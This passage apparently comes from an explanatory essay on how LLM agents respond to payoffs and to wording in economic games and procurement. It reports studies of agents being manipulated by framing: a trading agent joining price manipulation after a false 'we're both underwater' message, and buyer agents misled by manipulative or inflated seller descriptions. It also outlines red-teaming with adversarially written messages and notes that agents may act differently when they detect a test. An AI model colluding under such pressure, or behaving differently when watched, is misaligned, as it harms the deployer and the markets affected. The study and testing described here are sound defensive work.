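A common remedy is to add half a cooperative choice and half a defection to each cell. If x of n choices were cooperative, the adjusted rate is

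(x + 0.5)/(n + 1).

This turns 0 out of 300 into about 0.17%. But the estimate of β then depends on the number of runs. With q = 1/2, GPT-4's results among executives give β ≈ 2.1. The same perfect split would give 1.4 with 30 runs per game and 2.9 with 3,000, so we know only that β is large.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a measure of payoff-sensitivity that uses this adjustment. They divide the payoffs by their range, which is 8 points in all four games, and assume that q is 1/2. Payoff-sensitivity in each game is the logit of the adjusted cooperation rate, divided by Δu. They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 20 to 20. They offer the measure for future experiments and don't report any values.

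The upper limit prevents extreme rates from producing enormous estimates, but the lower limit loses information. For GPT-4 playing a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives about −11, because the model nearly always chose the action that earned less. The lower limit raises this to 0, which would make the model's choices look the same as random play.

The measure also has no equivalent of α, so a habit can look like a response to payoffs. For GPT-3.5 as an executive, it gives 6.2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in Prisoner's Delight. The scores differ because the model tended to defect whatever the payoffs, and defecting gives the higher payoff only in the prisoner's dilemma. Fitting one equation to several games avoids this error because α captures the habit.

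For open models, an experimenter can often avoid the problem of extreme rates by reading the probability of each answer directly, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* does. This method can distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. It is harder to use when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

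### Runs, wordings and models

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that 300 runs of one prompt may be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt, but that treating them as 300 independent participants makes the results look more certain than they are. More runs give a better estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but they don't show how it would answer if the experimenter had described the same friends in slightly different words.

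Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out the mathematics for tests that vary many features at once. With one model, one game and one frame, the formula reduces to

variance of the average = σ²_w/V + σ²_r/(V × n),

where V is the number of wordings and n is the number of runs of each. σ²_w measures how much the cooperation rate varies between wordings, and σ²_r how much answers vary between runs of the same wording. Increasing n reduces only the second term.

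Suppose a model cooperates about half the time on average, but its rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the experimenter runs one wording 300 times, the standard error (the typical size of the error in an average) is about 15 points. The usual formula, which ignores the variation between wordings, gives 3 points. If the experimenter instead runs 30 wordings ten times each, the true standard error falls to about 4 points with the same total number of runs.

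The opposite mistake is to run each wording only once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single answer reflects both the prompt and chance, so random variation can look like sensitivity to wording. The experimenter needs at least a few runs of each wording to tell the two apart.

Researchers have to measure the effect of wording in each case. In Messing's safety data, where language models judged other models' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The experiments on games suggest that wording can matter much more there. Messing recommends running a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variation before deciding how to allocate the remaining runs.

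The equation for the choice can include this variation:

logit Pr(cooperate) = α + a_w + (β + b_w)Δu + (γ + c_w)F + δFΔu.

Here w stands for a pair of matched wordings, one about executives and one about friends. The terms a_w, b_w and c_w are that pair's departures from the average in, respectively, the general tendency to cooperate, the response to payoffs and the response to the frame. If c_w varies widely, some ways of mentioning a friend have a much larger effect than others, and the average γ poorly predicts the effect of any one of them. Lin recommends models of this general kind and warns that some common methods for grouped data become unreliable with fewer than about 20 groups, which is one reason to write at least 20 pairs.

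*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of a different subject, gives an example of how to count observations. The researchers treat a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one analysis, this reduces 195 rows of data to 75 units. They warn that counting the answers separately always overstates the amount of information in the data.

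The right calculation also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's summary of its guidance, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider range of questions the set represents. Repeated runs of one prompt measure the first kind of performance, which is enough for a company that will always use that prompt, but a company whose agent will negotiate with strangers needs to measure the second kind by testing many wordings, because strangers choose their own words.

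The same reasoning applies to models, so even a perfect experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 would have a sample of only three. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models, because a sample that small can't show how language models in general respond to payoffs or frames.

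## Predicting what an agent will do from its incentives

Anyone who sets a price, a fine or a bonus assumes that whoever faces it will respond to the payoff. A company that adds a late-delivery penalty to a contract, for example, expects earlier deliveries. People who test agents assume that the behaviour they see under one wording will hold under others. Both assumptions matter more when nobody checks an agent's individual decisions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that in procurement, an agent's offers and concessions directly determine contract terms, and a systematic error can repeat across many transactions.

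### One bargain in two wordings

Suppose an agent buys parts for a company, and a supplier asks for $2,000 more than the agreed price. If the agent refuses, the company has to switch suppliers. Refusing is cheaper if switching costs $1,000, and paying is cheaper if it costs $3,000. The supplier can present the request as a renegotiation or as a favour to a partner. Assume for now that the companies' history is the same in both cases and that the choice has no later consequences. The four kinds of agent from the first section might then act as follows.

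| What the agent responds to | Renegotiation, switching costs $1,000 | Renegotiation, switching costs $3,000 | Favour, switching costs $1,000 | Favour, switching costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Description only | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Both | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Neither | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Now suppose the company can keep a backup supplier ready for $600 per order, which cuts the cost of switching from $3,000 to $1,000. An agent that follows only the payoffs will switch instead of paying the extra $2,000. This saves the company $1,000 per request, or $400 after paying for the backup. An agent that responds to both the payoffs and the story will also switch when the supplier renegotiates, but it will keep paying when the supplier asks for a favour, and the company will get no benefit from the $600.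 A tester who had tried only the renegotiation would have recommended the backup contract.

Even a binding penalty won't change the behavior of an agent that follows only the description, so the company would have to limit what the agent can spend or control what it reads.

### When the other side writes part of the prompt

The supplier's message becomes part of the agent's prompt, so the supplier partly controls how the decision is framed. An average over many wordings is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Suppose the agent pays 5% of the time under each of nineteen wordings and 90% of the time under a twentieth. The average is about 9%, but a supplier who discovers the twentieth wording can use it every time.

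*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, as a bank's silver trader in a simulation based on chat transcripts from a real lawsuit. A trader at another bank repeatedly asked it for help manipulating the price. Each wording of the request was tested in ten simulations, with six scored requests in each. The agent traded in the requested direction 5% of the time when the request was neutral, 10% when it mentioned a shared gain, 25% when it mentioned a shared loss, and 33% when it also made the agent responsible for preventing the loss.

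The first of these blaming messages included the words "we're both underwater", meaning that both banks were losing money. In the example that Margolin prints, this was false, and the agent could have checked it against its own records, which showed no silver position and no loss that day. In contrast, when the agent's own management reported large losses or profits, with a threat of closure or a prospect of expansion, the agent's trading volume rose 10 to 19 times but it didn't collude more.

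Stronger models may be harder to exploit. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions. Frontier models largely resisted it, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent money to the manipulators.

But an agent that resists manipulative language can still be misled if the other side controls the facts. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), seller agents wrote short descriptions of real data tools, and buyer agents chose among the tools from those descriptions alone. The sellers' only instruction was to get their tools selected more often. Under all five seller models, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools delivered, though buyers did about as well as before under four of them. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, buyers' success on Amazon tools fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the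 28% expected from random choice. The descriptions had become so similar that buyers chose by position in the list. The buyers were recent commercial agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had no way to check the claims.

### Many copies of one model

If a wording works on one copy of a model, it will probably work on other copies too. A request for a favour that would get different responses from a thousand human buyers may succeed with every company that uses the same model.

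Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how similarly copies of the same model answer. They asked 16 models and a group of people to name things such as a letter or a city. When they rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. The copies responded to the payoffs but could not fully avoid giving the same answers.

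Forecasting gives an idea of how little variety extra copies add. If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the agents are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. Responses to a frame may be more or less correlated than forecasting errors, so these numbers are only a guide.

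As models improve, buying them from several companies may not make them much less correlated. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

A shared shift doesn't always last, though. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), nearly all agents in a simulated freight market made the same choices on the first day, but whether they kept doing so depended on how prices, capacities and ratings adjusted. Price changes can only break up a shared choice if the agents respond to prices. If they follow only the description, a popular carrier can raise its price without losing them.

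### A number already filled in

Companies often give agents forms with some values already filled in. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts tested the effect of such defaults in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (October 2026).

In the shared-resource game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens. If the group takes X tokens, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X. Each player earns 13.2 if everyone takes 11 and loses 7.8 if everyone takes 26. In equilibrium, each player takes about 18. In the threshold public-good game, each of four players contributes between 0 and 30 units, and the group succeeds if the total reaches 60.

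Seven models played each game once, without reasoning first. In some prompts, the researchers filled in a default answer, such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The table shows how many percentage points the default added to the probability of choosing that number, averaged over models and default values.

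| Sentence after the default | Shared resource | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 53 | 41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 70 | 43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 42 | 15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 70 | 32 |

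All four sentences leave the player free to choose, but their effects on some models differed widely. Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with probabilities of 27%, 90%, 0% and 90% under the four wordings, in order. Under every wording, GPT-5.1 chose it at least 92% of the time and Llama 3.3 at most 1%.

In Montero-Porras and colleagues' averages for each model and wording, differences between models account for about 38% of the variation in the shared-resource game, and differences between wordings for 33%. In the threshold game, the shares are 61% and 11%. These figures don't support their conclusion that the wording matters more than the model. The remaining variation in both games comes from particular combinations of model and wording, so testing a model with one wording poorly predicts how it will act under another.

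Following a default can be sensible. If all four players see a default of 15 in the threshold game, they can use it to reach exactly 60. (The prompt doesn't make clear whether players get their contributions back, which affects how tempting it is to contribute nothing, but not the comparison between prompts with and without a default.) Following a default of 26 in the shared-resource game is much harder to justify, because a player who expects the other three to follow it should take only 7. The models may have treated the number as a recommendation, or as a decision someone had already made.

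An earlier study of older models, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), concluded that models respond to defaults and suggestions more strongly than people do. The newer comparison had mixed results. A default of 11 lowered first choices by 1.5 tokens for people and 5.5 for the models, while a default of 23 raised them by 5.4 for people and 3.3 for the models.

Reasoning may not remove the effect of preselecting an option. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents chose products on a screen. Preselecting a product raised its share of choices from about 50% to 92% for agents that didn't reason, and to 86% for agents set to reason at length.

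### The same instructions in prose and in bullet points

A deployer can also change an agent's behaviour without meaning to. The second October 2026 study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The agent's persona was a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, and the researchers wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. They also compared the two prompts from the previous section, one with textbook action names and one with moral names, using the prose persona for both.

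Each condition had 30 runs. The table shows changes in cooperation in percentage points. The middle column shows the average absolute change against four scripted opponents.

| Model | Bullets instead of prose, two copies | Bullets instead of prose, scripted opponents | Moral names instead of textbook names, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | 27.1 | +19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | 31.5 | +0.8 |
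| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | 7.0 | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | 10.1 | +2.2 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written in prose, but in only 23.0% when it was written as bullets. The bulleted version ends with a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", but that phrase alone can't explain the drop, because the table version also contains it and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with that version. The program also counted any answer it couldn't parse as a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would have lowered the measured cooperation rate.

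Moral action names had a smaller and less consistent effect. They clearly raised cooperation only for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's change was statistically significant but tiny, and the changes in the other two models could easily be due to chance.

An effect measured against scripted opponents can grow when copies of a model play each other, probably because each copy reacts to the other's defections, but it can also nearly disappear. Writing GPT-5.2's persona as a table instead of prose changed its cooperation by an average of 58.9 points against scripted opponents, but by only 1.2 points between two copies. A company that tested its agent only against scripts could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate such effects in a market full of similar agents.

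Other parts of the system mattered less in this game. Presenting the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. In a separate simulation of a social network with 100 agents, rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets to prose made GPT-5.2 direct about 5 percentage points more of its replies and reposts to others with different views.

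Instructions about tone can have economic effects too. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyer agents told to be angry rarely reached a deal, while those told to be happy reached the most, although the economic constraints were the same.

### Why an agent shouldn't ignore the description

Responding to the description can be useful, because a payoff table is itself a description that somebody wrote, and it always leaves something out. In Engel and colleagues' price-fixing story, for example, an agent that read only the numbers couldn't have considered the customers. No company can assign a payoff to every promise, courtesy and safety concern that its agent will encounter, so it has to rely on the agent to understand what the table leaves out.

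Friendship and business have different norms, for good reasons. Someone who billed a friend for every favour would misunderstand friendship, and an official who awarded public contracts as favours would be corrupt. Even if the money were the same in both cases, an agent that treated them alike would behave badly in at least one.

In our purchasing example, the word "partner" might indicate a relationship that will continue. Suppose that granting the favour costs the company $1,000 more than refusing, and that a supplier who returns it will save the company $3,000 later. Granting the favour is then worthwhile if the chance of the supplier returning it is more than one in three. So it may have been wrong to assume that the two requests were the same bargain.

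Ignoring words can even reduce an agent's earnings, because words help players coordinate, as in the "let's-get-9" game. If two agents won a prize only for naming the same letter of the alphabet, agents that ignored the labels would match once in 26 attempts on average.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, makes a broader argument for context-sensitivity. It argues that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but that judgement, which Anthropic generally prefers, copes better with situations nobody anticipated. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

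An agent of this kind can still be predictable. We can often predict what an experienced buyer will do if we know the contract, the history and the customs of the trade as well as the payoffs. We don't need to know how the buyer's instructions were formatted.

### Telling relevant facts from irrelevant wording

The defence applies to information that gives the agent a reason to choose differently, but not to an abbreviation, a bullet point or the order of the options. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* draws a similar line between context-relevant and context-irrelevant changes. It counts a change as relevant if the change has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory, and it includes the framing of the game in that group.

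That criterion suits a simulation of people, but a company deploying an agent needs a stricter one. People respond to blame, but a bank wouldn't want its trading agent to join in price manipulation because another trader blamed it. A detail is relevant to the company if learning that it was true would change what the company wants the agent to choose.

To test for both kinds of response, the deployer can vary the facts and the wording separately. In the favour example, the agent could see records showing that the supplier has returned either half of its past favours, worth $3,000 each, or none of them. Half of $3,000 is more than the extra $1,000, so the agent should do the favour in the first case but not in the second.

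| Records of past favours | The message asks for a favour to a partner | The message asks for a new price |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier returned half | Pay | Pay |
| Supplier returned none | Refuse | Refuse |

A good agent's choices change between the rows but not between the columns. If they change between the columns, the agent is responding to the supplier's wording even though it has better evidence. If they don't change between the rows, the agent is ignoring something it should use. An agent can fail in this second way and still get a high robustness score.

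When an agent has no records to check, a supplier's words may be its only evidence, and responding to them can be reasonable at first. Suppose half of all suppliers are real partners, and that 80% of partners and 20% of the others call their requests favours. A supplier who uses the word is then 80% likely to be a partner. But if agents reward the word, every supplier will start using it, and the probability will fall back to 50%. Askell and colleagues make a related point when they describe Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions may send the same message. A deployer should therefore ask whether someone without the relationship could write the same words just as easily.

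The deployer can test defaults the same way. It could tell the agent in one prompt that the purchasing department chose the filled-in quantity after checking the stock, and in another that a program picked it at random. The agent should give weight to the quantity in the first case and ignore it in the second, regardless of the wording used to introduce it.

The deployer can look for exploitable wordings by having another model write the supplier's messages and keeping those that get the most money, since the worst result matters more for security than the average. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a test of this type for online shopping. A seller's agent sees how often buyer agents choose each of eight products, then rewrites one product's description without inventing features. The price and the product stay the same, so any gain in sales would come from the new description.

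These tests should use the exact instructions, layout and memory that the agent will have at work, and include other copies of the model if the agent will interact with them there. Using real past correspondence would make the messages less likely to look like a test, because an agent that recognises a test could behave differently.

If some wordings still work, the company can enforce a spending limit outside the model. Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules make sense when not having them would reward manipulation. A $500 limit on unapproved price increases would stop the $2,000 favour however the supplier worded it, but a person would also have to approve justified increases above that amount.
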